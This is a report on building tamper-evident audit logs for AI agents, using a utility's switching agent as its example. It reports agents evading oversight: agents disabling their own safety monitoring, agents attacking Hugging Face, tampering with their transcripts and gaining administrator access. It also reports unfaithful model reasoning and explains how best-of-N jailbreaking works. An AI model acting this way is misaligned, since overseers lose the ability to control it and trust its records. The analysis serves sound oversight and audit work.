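An investigator can sometimes fill such a gap from another source. If the diagram store keeps old versions and its clock agrees with the agent's, its history would show which version was current at 14:02:12. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which investigators could partly recover information about responsibility even when conventional logs were missing. But partial information is a poor basis for deciding who endangered a crew, and logging the version number takes only a few bytes.

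### What ordinary IT logs leave out

Most computer systems already keep logs. The diagram store would record that an account read the diagram for line 12 at 14:02:12 and that the request succeeded. If five agents share that account, nobody can tell which one made the request. If the agent uses the engineer's login, the log shows the engineer opening a diagram they never saw. Giving each agent its own account solves both problems, but the entry still doesn't show which task the agent was working on or what it had read a moment earlier. An investigator can ask a human employee about these things afterwards, but an agent's working context usually disappears when the job ends unless someone saves it.

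*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds the same weakness in the records that agent builders keep for themselves. A history of tool calls may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or who can retract it. Developers made these histories for fixing bugs, and they are good enough for that. Shah and Kathrotia report that researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks sequences of events against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could not test a rule such as "an engineer signs before the list goes out" and could only flag types of action that are generally risky.

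*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that carmakers must already trace vehicle software from end to end, but it found no equivalent requirement for agents in power systems. It urges the power industry to build "utility-grade audit trails" before an accident forces the industry to do so.

### Identifiers that pass between agents

An agent can delegate part of a job to another agent. For example, the drafting agent might send the load calculation to a contractor's agent, which asks a third agent for weather data. Each agent keeps its own log, so an investigator needs a way to join the logs.

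*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a record for every call between agents. One identifier stays the same for the whole job, from the engineer's request onwards. Each task also has its own identifier and carries the identifier of the task that called it. The investigator can follow these links from the weather request through the load calculation and the draft to the engineer. The record also contains the verified identities of both agents, the permissions that came with the call, the time and the outcome.

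If one agent fails to pass the identifiers on, the investigator has to match the logs by time, which is hard when fifty jobs are running at once or two companies' clocks differ by a few seconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* links the logs more reliably by storing a fingerprint of the calling agent's log entry, along with the authority that agent delegated. With that record, the company could see that the drafting agent had asked for a calculation and that the contractor's agent had then requested the whole network diagram.

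*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. Whoever runs the orchestration layer is responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and companies. In this example, that is either the electricity company or its integrator, and the contract should specify which.

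An agent identifier shows which software ran but not on whose behalf. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, makes this point about the agent fields in a widely used logging format. In the electricity company's chain, record 2 includes this information in the words "on behalf of engineer 117".

### Why a rerun can give a different list

The log has to record the model's output as well as the request, even though this takes more storage, because running the request again may not return the same output. A developer can reduce the randomness in a model's output by fixing the "seed", the number that starts its random choices. But OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard log fields from an open-source project, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

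Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same request. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one open-weight model the same request 1,000 times with its randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which occasionally changes a word, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. The researchers removed the effect by rewriting the calculations, but a customer of a hosted model can't do that.

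The conditions the system ran under will also have changed by the time of the investigation. The supplier may have retired the model or added a classifier, and the diagram store will have moved on to version 89. For tests, Qi and colleagues recommend fixed seeds, pinned tools and frozen copies of retrieved data. A log has to preserve the same things for anyone to attempt a faithful rerun.

Reruns are still useful as experiments, but a single rerun is not enough. If the agent names the wrong switch one time in five on this input, one rerun will probably return a correct list, which proves nothing. The investigator can instead run the job 100 times with a suspicious document from a contractor and 100 times without it. If the error appears in 30 of the lists produced with the document and one produced without it, the document almost certainly contributed. This test requires the original inputs,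 so the log has to contain them.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be very useful to an investigator. If an agent wrote that it had left out an earthing point because the adjoining section was already earthed, the investigator knows at once which assumption to check. The rest of the log wouldn't contain that lead, since a record that the model received a diagram doesn't show how the model interpreted it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, treats links between evidence and the claims it supports as something log formats still need to add.

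A model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions they gave to models built to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

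Newer models may do better, and findings from hints in exam questions may not carry over to network diagrams. But in both experiments, the researchers could measure the gap between the model's explanation and the actual cause only because they had planted the cause themselves. An investigator doesn't know the cause in advance and can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is accurate or merely plausible.

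Designers of logs disagree about whether to record an agent's reasoning. The Singapore Consensus asks agent developers to record it, including plans that the agent rejected. *AgentTrace* (2026) likewise logs the agent's deliberations as a "cognitive" layer beside its operations and their context. *Agent Flight Recorder* omits reasoning and records only the action that the model proposed. It argues that reasoning varies between models and versions, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the developer's contract may forbid customers to log it.

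Where the contract allows it, the case for keeping the model's reasoning is stronger, provided that the log labels it as the model's own account. An investigator can then use it to find things to check without having to believe it. Qi and colleagues sensibly say that a reviewer should be able to verify any important claim of compliance from logged evidence, without relying on the model's explanation. For example, if the agent writes "I checked the outage calendar", the reviewer can verify that from record 5.

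### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Two standards now in preparation would specify what suppliers should log. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers all AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to support the EU AI Act. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good deal of guidance on choosing log fields but little detail on particular ones. The events a system has to detect and log depend on risk. The draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups: normal operation, such as a user's request or a software error; automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack or of drift in the model; and human oversight. A typical entry has a time, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. An annex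 provides an information model (a sample structure for this data), which suppliers don't have to adopt.

The draft is too flexible in places. It says that entries "should" have timestamps, which in a standard is a recommendation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the required information mainly in terms of errors: codes, messages, severity, retries and recovery steps. But a list with the wrong switch in step 7 produces no error code, so a supplier could follow the draft closely and still fail to log the events that matter most to the electricity company, unless its risk assessment had identified them.

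The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is better on this point. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a missing earthing point. It links the depth of logging to the hazard, adds requirements where harm is irreversible, and calls for suppliers to keep reassessing which events they log. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording who changed step 7, which the electricity company's investigator also wants to know.

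*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one fits it to the AI Act and maps its clauses to the law. The European draft therefore cites ISO/IEC 24970 among the texts a supplier needs in order to comply.

Neither the international nor the European logging standard was settled in early December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was still listed as a final draft in December. The project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the planned German edition, already cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so it may be about to be published or may just have been. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May, and publication is planned for May 2027. Until the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal,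 following it creates no legal presumption that a system complies.

### A minimum trace and an open convention

A company that needs a log before then can choose from several lists of fields. Qi and colleagues propose a "minimum viable" trace with six groups of fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the fields in AI logs so that different monitoring tools can read them, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents.

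| | Qi and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Session and agent | Episode; anonymous user or session | Conversation; agent's name, identifier and version |
| Model and settings | Versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy | Model requested, model that answered, and settings such as randomness |
| Instructions, input and output | A summary of the plan, with the agent's confidence if available | Available, but off by default |
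| Tool calls | Details, outputs and errors | Tool name and errors; details and results only if the user opts in |
| Permission | Permission checks and policy decisions | No field |
| Human decision | Alerts, approvals and takeovers | No field |

The research proposal is much closer to what an investigator needs, although it would be stronger if it included the full input. But nobody has to implement it, and other researchers propose different minimum requirements. For example, *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) records who was accountable for each task and why the system accepted or blocked it, but not yet which model did the work.

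OpenTelemetry's great advantage is that monitoring tools can use it. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so the log would show when Claude Fable's fallback model answered a request, provided the supplier reports the switch. By default, the convention leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs, which are bulky and often confidential. That is reasonable for debugging, but if a company installs the convention and keeps the defaults, its log won't contain the draft. The convention is also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* that the project moved it to its own repository in June and had made no official release from there by 21 August.

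Shah and Kathrotia note that existing tracing systems can carry their richer records, which include the approval, its identifier and how many times the agent has used that approval. The electricity company could adopt OpenTelemetry's names, turn on the content fields and add its own fields for permission and approval.

### Volume and sampling

Consider a large operator whose agents complete 50,000 runs a day, each with 40 events of 4 kilobytes:

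50,000 × 40 × 4 kB = 8 GB a day

Over six months this comes to about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storing it in the cloud costs about $30 a month at a typical price of around two cents per gigabyte per month, though tools for searching it cost considerably more. At 5,000 lists a year, the switching agent's log would grow by only 0.8 gigabytes annually.

The estimate assumes that each event is small, but an agent usually resends its whole working context to the model at every step. If each run makes ten calls with 400 kilobytes of text apiece, saving every call in full takes 200 gigabytes a day, or over 36 terabytes in six months. Most of that text is repeated, so the company can store each document once and reference it in the event. OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately in live systems where volume or confidentiality is a concern. Separate storage also lets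 the company restrict who may read the content.

Logging takes space and a little time. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and making a tamper-evident record of it. Forty such delays would add about a third of a second to a run, while the switching agent takes 35 seconds to write a list.

Operators with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their logs. A sample is enough to measure averages, such as how long a request takes, but is poorly suited to investigating rare events. If an operator handles 50,000 runs a day and one in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, it has five such failures a day. If it keeps a random 1% of its logs, it has a record of about one failure every 20 days. When a regulator asks about a particular failure, there is a 99% chance that the operator has no record of it.

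Sampling single events instead of whole runs is worse. If the system drops just 1% of events at random, the chance that all 40 events of a run survive is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of the chains would have a gap, and the missing event might be the signature.

Some systems are more selective about which runs they keep. They can decide at the start of a run, but the only information available then is little more than the type of operation, the model and the server, none of which shows whether the run will go wrong. They can also wait until the run ends and keep every one that produced an error. This catches timeouts and crashes, but it would discard the run that named the wrong switch, because every step of it succeeded.

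It is safer to sample only what no investigator will need, such as readings of memory use, and to keep every input, action, permission, approval and configuration change. The company also has to decide what happens when the log fails. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires suppliers to document how a system reacts if its log memory overflows. The switching agent can stop, since an engineer can write the list by hand. An agent that balances supply on the grid from minute to minute may have to continue without a log, and should then at least count the events it failed to record.

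## Protecting logs from alteration and using them after an incident

In the switching example, record 9 shows the engineer's change to step 7. If that change was a mistake, the engineer has a reason to want the record altered, and the agent's supplier has a reason to want it left unchanged. A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect an edit, though it can't stop someone with access from making one.

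### Hash chains

The usual method relies on fingerprints like the one on the signed list. A hash function computes each from a text, typically as a 32-byte code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that gives the same code. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint 2)

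The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters. Somebody has edited entry 2 to say that the engineer saved the draft unchanged.

| Entry | Fingerprint stored in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model returns draft A, in which step 7 opens switch 214 | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Engineer 117 changes step 7 to switch 241 | 5d09 | c7e2 |
| 3. Engineer 117 signs the list | e836 | 1b90 |

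An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints finds a mismatch at entry 2. The editor could replace 5d09 with c7e2, but the mismatch would move to entry 3, whose stored fingerprint depends on 5d09. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log. A program can do that in moments, and the new chain will be consistent. The auditor can expose the edit only with an older fingerprint kept elsewhere, such as a note that the log ended in e836 that afternoon.

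The last entry is the easiest to change without detection because no later fingerprint depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test in which researchers edited or deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain of fingerprints revealed the change at nine of them, but not at the final entry.

### Hash trees

The large operator with 50,000 runs a day and 40 events per run logs two million events daily. A regulator might ask it to prove that one of them was in the log on a given day. With a chain, the operator would also have to supply a fingerprint for every later event. For an event halfway through the day, those fingerprints would total about 32 megabytes.

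A hash tree makes the proof much shorter. The software takes the fingerprint of each event, joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. In a log of four events, the operator can prove that event 3 is present by supplying the event itself, the fingerprint of event 4 and the joint fingerprint of events 1 and 2. The regulator combines them and checks that the result matches a root it already holds. Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof:

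2²¹ = 2,097,152

21 × 32 bytes = 672 bytes

So 21 fingerprints are enough for two million events, and the regulator doesn't have to see any of the others.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree for logs that keep growing. By their figures, the proof for a random event in a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The tree can also prove that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so an auditor who kept yesterday's root can confirm that nobody has rewritten yesterday's events.

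Hash trees already work on a far larger scale than any operator needs. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses them to protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### Missing, false and deleted entries

A valid proof shows that an event's entry is in the log and that nobody has changed the entry since the auditor's root was made. It does not show that the log is complete or accurate. The software may have omitted an event or written a false entry, or someone may have deleted the latest entries.

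*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two problems on coding agents. The researchers modified the software that runs one agent and writes its record, so that it left out a model reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. All 28 records passed the software's own hash-chain check. The researchers also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

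Records can also lose entries when nobody is tampering. In the same study, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had a second record to compare them with.

The remedy for missing entries is to record events from outside the system being logged. Dai and colleagues had a separate program log all traffic between the agent software and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. They then checked this record and the system's own log against each other. Across 84 runs, using comparison rules fixed beforehand, they found 64 of 66 planted alterations and had no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

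That result is strong, but the rules needed work in an earlier round. Under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they extended the exemptions, it flagged one. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so an operator with longer jobs will probably need to tune the rules too.

Detecting a false entry requires comparing the log with an independent source that recorded the event directly. In another of the study's experiments, the agent software reported failed tests as passed to both the model and the record, so a log of the model's traffic contained the same false reports. The operating system had separately recorded whether each test program ended in success or failure, which exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The electricity company can use records from its substation equipment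 in the same way. If the agent's log shows that switch 241 opened at 08:34:50 but the substation recorded switch 214, the company knows that one of the records is wrong.

The developer may hold another independent copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored versions of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched their outside log exactly. An operator can run this check only while the developer keeps its copies, which depends on the contract.

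*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. A person may have used the same account, so the auditor can't say who sent the fourth. The proper verdict on that email is "undecidable", with a note of which record would have settled the matter. Similarly, when a log is lost, the auditor reports the loss and does not assume that an approval missing from the surviving records was never given.

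One unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim, but supporting it requires an independent record of every email. Similarly, if the electricity company tells its regulator that an engineer signs every switching list, it needs the switch operators' own record of the lists they received. The agent's log alone can't support the claim, however well it is protected.

The company can detect whether the end of a log has been cut off by giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor, the regulator or a commercial timestamping service. If the log later ends before that point, or contains a different history, the fingerprints will not match. This fingerprint protects only entries made before it was taken. An intruder who takes over the machine can delete newer entries and write false ones from then on.

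*Agent Flight Recorder* lodges a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every 100 events. It estimates the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, although fees fluctuate. At the lower price, the switching agent's 200,000 events a year would cost under $5. But 100 events, which cover only two or three switching lists, might take several hours to accumulate, so the company would do better to lodge a fingerprint every hour. That would take only 280 kilobytes a year. The company probably doesn't need a blockchain either. The main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute need not have agreed on a neutral record-keeper in advance, and a licensed utility already has a regulator that could serve as one.

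### Who controls the log

These measures help little if one administrator controls the agent, its log and the lodged fingerprints. Different people should run the agent and the log, and neither group should have control over the other's system. The agent's own account should be able to add log entries but not edit or delete them. Dai and colleagues gave the two record-keeping programs separate database accounts and made the logging software the agent's only route to the outside network. In their 84 runs, no attempt to connect by another route succeeded.

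A small utility with two IT staff can't divide the work like this. It can send a copy of each entry to an outside logging service as the agent works, but then another company holds the utility's data.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting records until a set date. *Agent Flight Recorder* considers a hash chain combined with such storage sufficient for internal audit. The combination is less convincing to an outsider, who may suspect that the company chose which events to record. If the software accidentally logs a password or a patient's name, nobody can remove it from write-once storage before the set date, so the company should screen entries before storing them.

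The company should also log who reads the logs. An outsider who studies the switching agent's records can learn which lines will be out of service next week and which engineers approve the work. The company should keep this access record on a system that the readers don't administer, to keep them from altering it.

If a log stops receiving entries, the agent may have no work or the logging may have failed. To distinguish the two, the software can write a short entry every minute, even when the agent is idle, and a separate monitor can raise an alarm if two in a row are missing. Numbering the entries exposes smaller gaps. The alarm should go to somebody outside the team that runs the agent, and the agent should have no permission to change it. This precaution applies to helpful agents as well as hostile ones. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring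 while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators have had few serious incidents on which to test agent records. The best documented occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Both companies investigated, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of its records.

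Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. The company's later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its explanation of the method. The agents had used an outside machine as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. It then matched the actions in those logs with its own platform's logs. The agents' logs made the reconstruction much more credible, but the company was lucky to get them, since a victim normally has only its own logs.

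Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's side. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an unsanctioned message board the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

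| Question | What the records showed | What they left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | How much the agents communicated elsewhere, though probably little |
| What did they do, and when? | Over 70,000 messages and files, most of them traceable to the agent that sent them | The exact time of individual actions; small parts of most transcripts were missing |
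| Were the records genuine? | Over 7% of transcripts were false in places, because agents had tampered with them; every case found was small and obvious | Whether agents had edited or deleted other records afterwards |
| Why did they attack? | Their written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored | Whether that reasoning was accurate, and whether the AI tools that summarised it had understood it |

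The counts are the firmest of these findings because the investigators could compare two sources. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the transcripts covered most of the activity. The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts had been much less complete, and OpenAI supplied the larger set only on their third visit.

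The order of events was harder to establish. Transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without a timestamp on every event, the investigators had to develop a method for estimating the times, which they tested on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

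METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. An hourly copy on a separate system, or even an hourly fingerprint, would probably have shown whether the board had been altered.

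The agents' motive is the least certain finding. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read their reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. METR had better evidence, although a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. The investigators could not test either explanation by rerunning the main model under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

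Another weakness is that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The model produced well over a thousand pages. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no instance of the model lying but was not confident it could spot one. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. An electricity company would struggle to pay that much if its own agents went wrong on this scale.

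OpenAI also limited the inquiry, excluding how well its safeguards had worked, the later compromise of its own systems and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but acknowledged considering the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. The findings about the agents' behaviour deserve considerable trust, but they can't establish whether OpenAI should have caught the attack sooner.

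### Delay, storage and theft

Making logs tamper-evident adds little processing time or storage. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests, a complete recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, or about two milliseconds for a run of 40 events. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch and signing its fingerprint, which it could do in the background. Each event's record took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log, but most of the difference came from recording more fields, and the chain and tree accounted for only 36 bytes.

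*AuditWeave* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, with hash-chained recording taking 93 times as long as adding entries to a simple list in memory. Even so, one processor core could record about 44,600 events a second, so the large operator's two million daily events would take 45 seconds. Both sets of measurements come from the designers' own prototypes, mostly on artificial workloads, but a real system could be a hundred times slower and still keep up.

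A second, independent record costs more. Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times as much space for theirs as for the original records, and 2.78 times as much in the form they stored. At those ratios, an operator that logs 8 gigabytes a day would have to store about 9 to 22 more gigabytes a day. Staff time is likely to be the larger expense, because somebody has to write comparison rules for each record format and investigate every mismatch.

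Each extra copy of a log is also another one that thieves could steal. An agent's log may contain network diagrams, customers' details and passwords that somebody pasted into a request, all labelled and in order. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July incident, agents obtained credentials for several of OpenAI's internal systems. An operator can reduce the danger by encrypting each event's contents separately and giving an auditor only the keys for the events under investigation, as *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed for the check. The mail gateway's record, for example, needs the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint but not the attachment.

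### Logs that nobody reads

An operator can pay for these measures and gain nothing, because a fingerprint exposes tampering only when somebody checks it. Crosby and Wallach say that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit it.

The July incident involved a related failure. OpenAI had extensive records, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Axios reports that there were warning signs weeks earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is now centralising its incident response.

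Having people read every log is impractical. Spending one minute on each of the large operator's 50,000 daily runs would take over 800 hours a day, or about a hundred full-time staff. Careful reading is also a poor way to find altered records. Dai and colleagues tested readers on original records and copies with one small change in each. The best AI model recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

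Software can verify every fingerprint and compare every entry with the second record, while people investigate the mismatches. Each month, the electricity company should still have somebody outside the agent's team pick twenty switching operations from the substation's own records and trace each one back through the signature, the draft and the engineer's request. The sample should come from the substation's records because a switching list that never entered the agent's log can't appear in a sample drawn from that log. If the reviewer can't trace an opened switch to a signature within a day, the company has found a fault in its records before an investigator needs them.

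## Who keeps prompts and outputs, and for how long

The electricity company keeps the switching agent's log, but every request to the model also passes through the developer's systems, and the developer may keep a copy to check for misuse. A hospital or bank may have promised its patients or clients that nobody outside its control would hold their records. Many regulated customers therefore wanted zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. In April 2026, Amazon still promised customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that it did not store their inputs or outputs and that no person would read them (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*).

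### Misuse that no single request reveals

Some attacks look harmless one request at a time, so a developer that checks each request and then discards it may miss them. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

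Other attackers simply repeat themselves. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, they send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, 500 of them will probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A system must store requests to detect that one person has sent the same question 500 times. A filter that keeps no record handles them as 500 unrelated attempts, so it stops nearly all of them but misses the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves sometimes use a customer's stolen login, which is hard to notice without a record of that customer's normal traffic.

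The reasoning is convincing, but outsiders can't tell how much retention helps in practice. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reports how many attacks were found only through stored data. A provider that keeps data for 30 days can also miss an attacker who asks two questions six weeks apart, unless the first was flagged.

### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

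Anthropic began requiring retention on the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applies to "Covered Models", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as Claude models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The six Covered Models are versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409 is a separate category.

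The default for Covered Models is to keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, whether the customer buys access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept everyone else's data. Those organisations could use older models as before, but requests to a Covered Model from a zero-retention workspace returned an error. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written to advise the analyst firm's clients, warned that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated.

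According to Forrester, Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data it retains or use it for anything except safety. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that automated systems examine the stored traffic and that, by default, no employee can open a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled route, for example after the automated systems flag possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can also see an access log and encrypt the data with keys they manage.

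Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, but it can keep material that is part of a safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* puts the limit for flagged content at two years. If a hospital's harmless question about a toxin triggers a classifier, Anthropic could therefore store a patient's details for much longer than a month.

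The legal exception applied in May 2025, when a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty lasted until September. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI held nothing of theirs to preserve. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long advised online services to collect little data and delete it quickly, since anything they store can be stolen or demanded in court. A company's promise to handle stored data well does not remove either risk.

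Forrester also remarked that the 30 days matched the review window in the White House order, and said this put safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order gives no agency a right to customers' prompts.

Customers objected at once. PYMNTS, citing other news reports, wrote the day after the launch that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. Anthropic had expected objections and conceded in a risk report quoted by Channel Insider that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

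### What changed between June and December

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers using the model on Amazon's cloud had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, whereas data for every earlier model had stayed within Amazon's boundary. The security research firm Securosis complained that this left Bedrock as Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". Amazon has since replaced the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the data for up to 30 days within its own boundary, has its own staff carry out any human review, and shares nothing with Anthropic.

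On 1 September Anthropic announced a broader alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. They included a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The programme has three options, and a customer can choose any of them:

- The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account.
- The customer manages the encryption keys.
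- Automated systems do all of the developer's review and send their warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the programme, but the cloud host bills the customer for storage and for moving data. The programme reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Until they can move to the new system, eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this concession. On Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026, and Amazon will then go back to keeping all Fable traffic for up to 30 days (AWS). A bank relying on it there in early December has a few weeks to set up its own storage or decide whether it can accept retention. Subscribers outside the enterprise plans stay under the June rule, as PYMNTS's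 *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports.

### Terms at the other developers and hosts

OpenAI presented its policy in August as an alternative to Anthropic's, but its default retention period is also 30 days. The comparison below uses the terms that OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft publish for business customers, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Microsoft's entry reflects its terms as of May.

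| Service and model | Kept by default | Who may read it | How a customer can limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable | All traffic, at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved staff, mainly for flagged content | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards; temporary zero retention |
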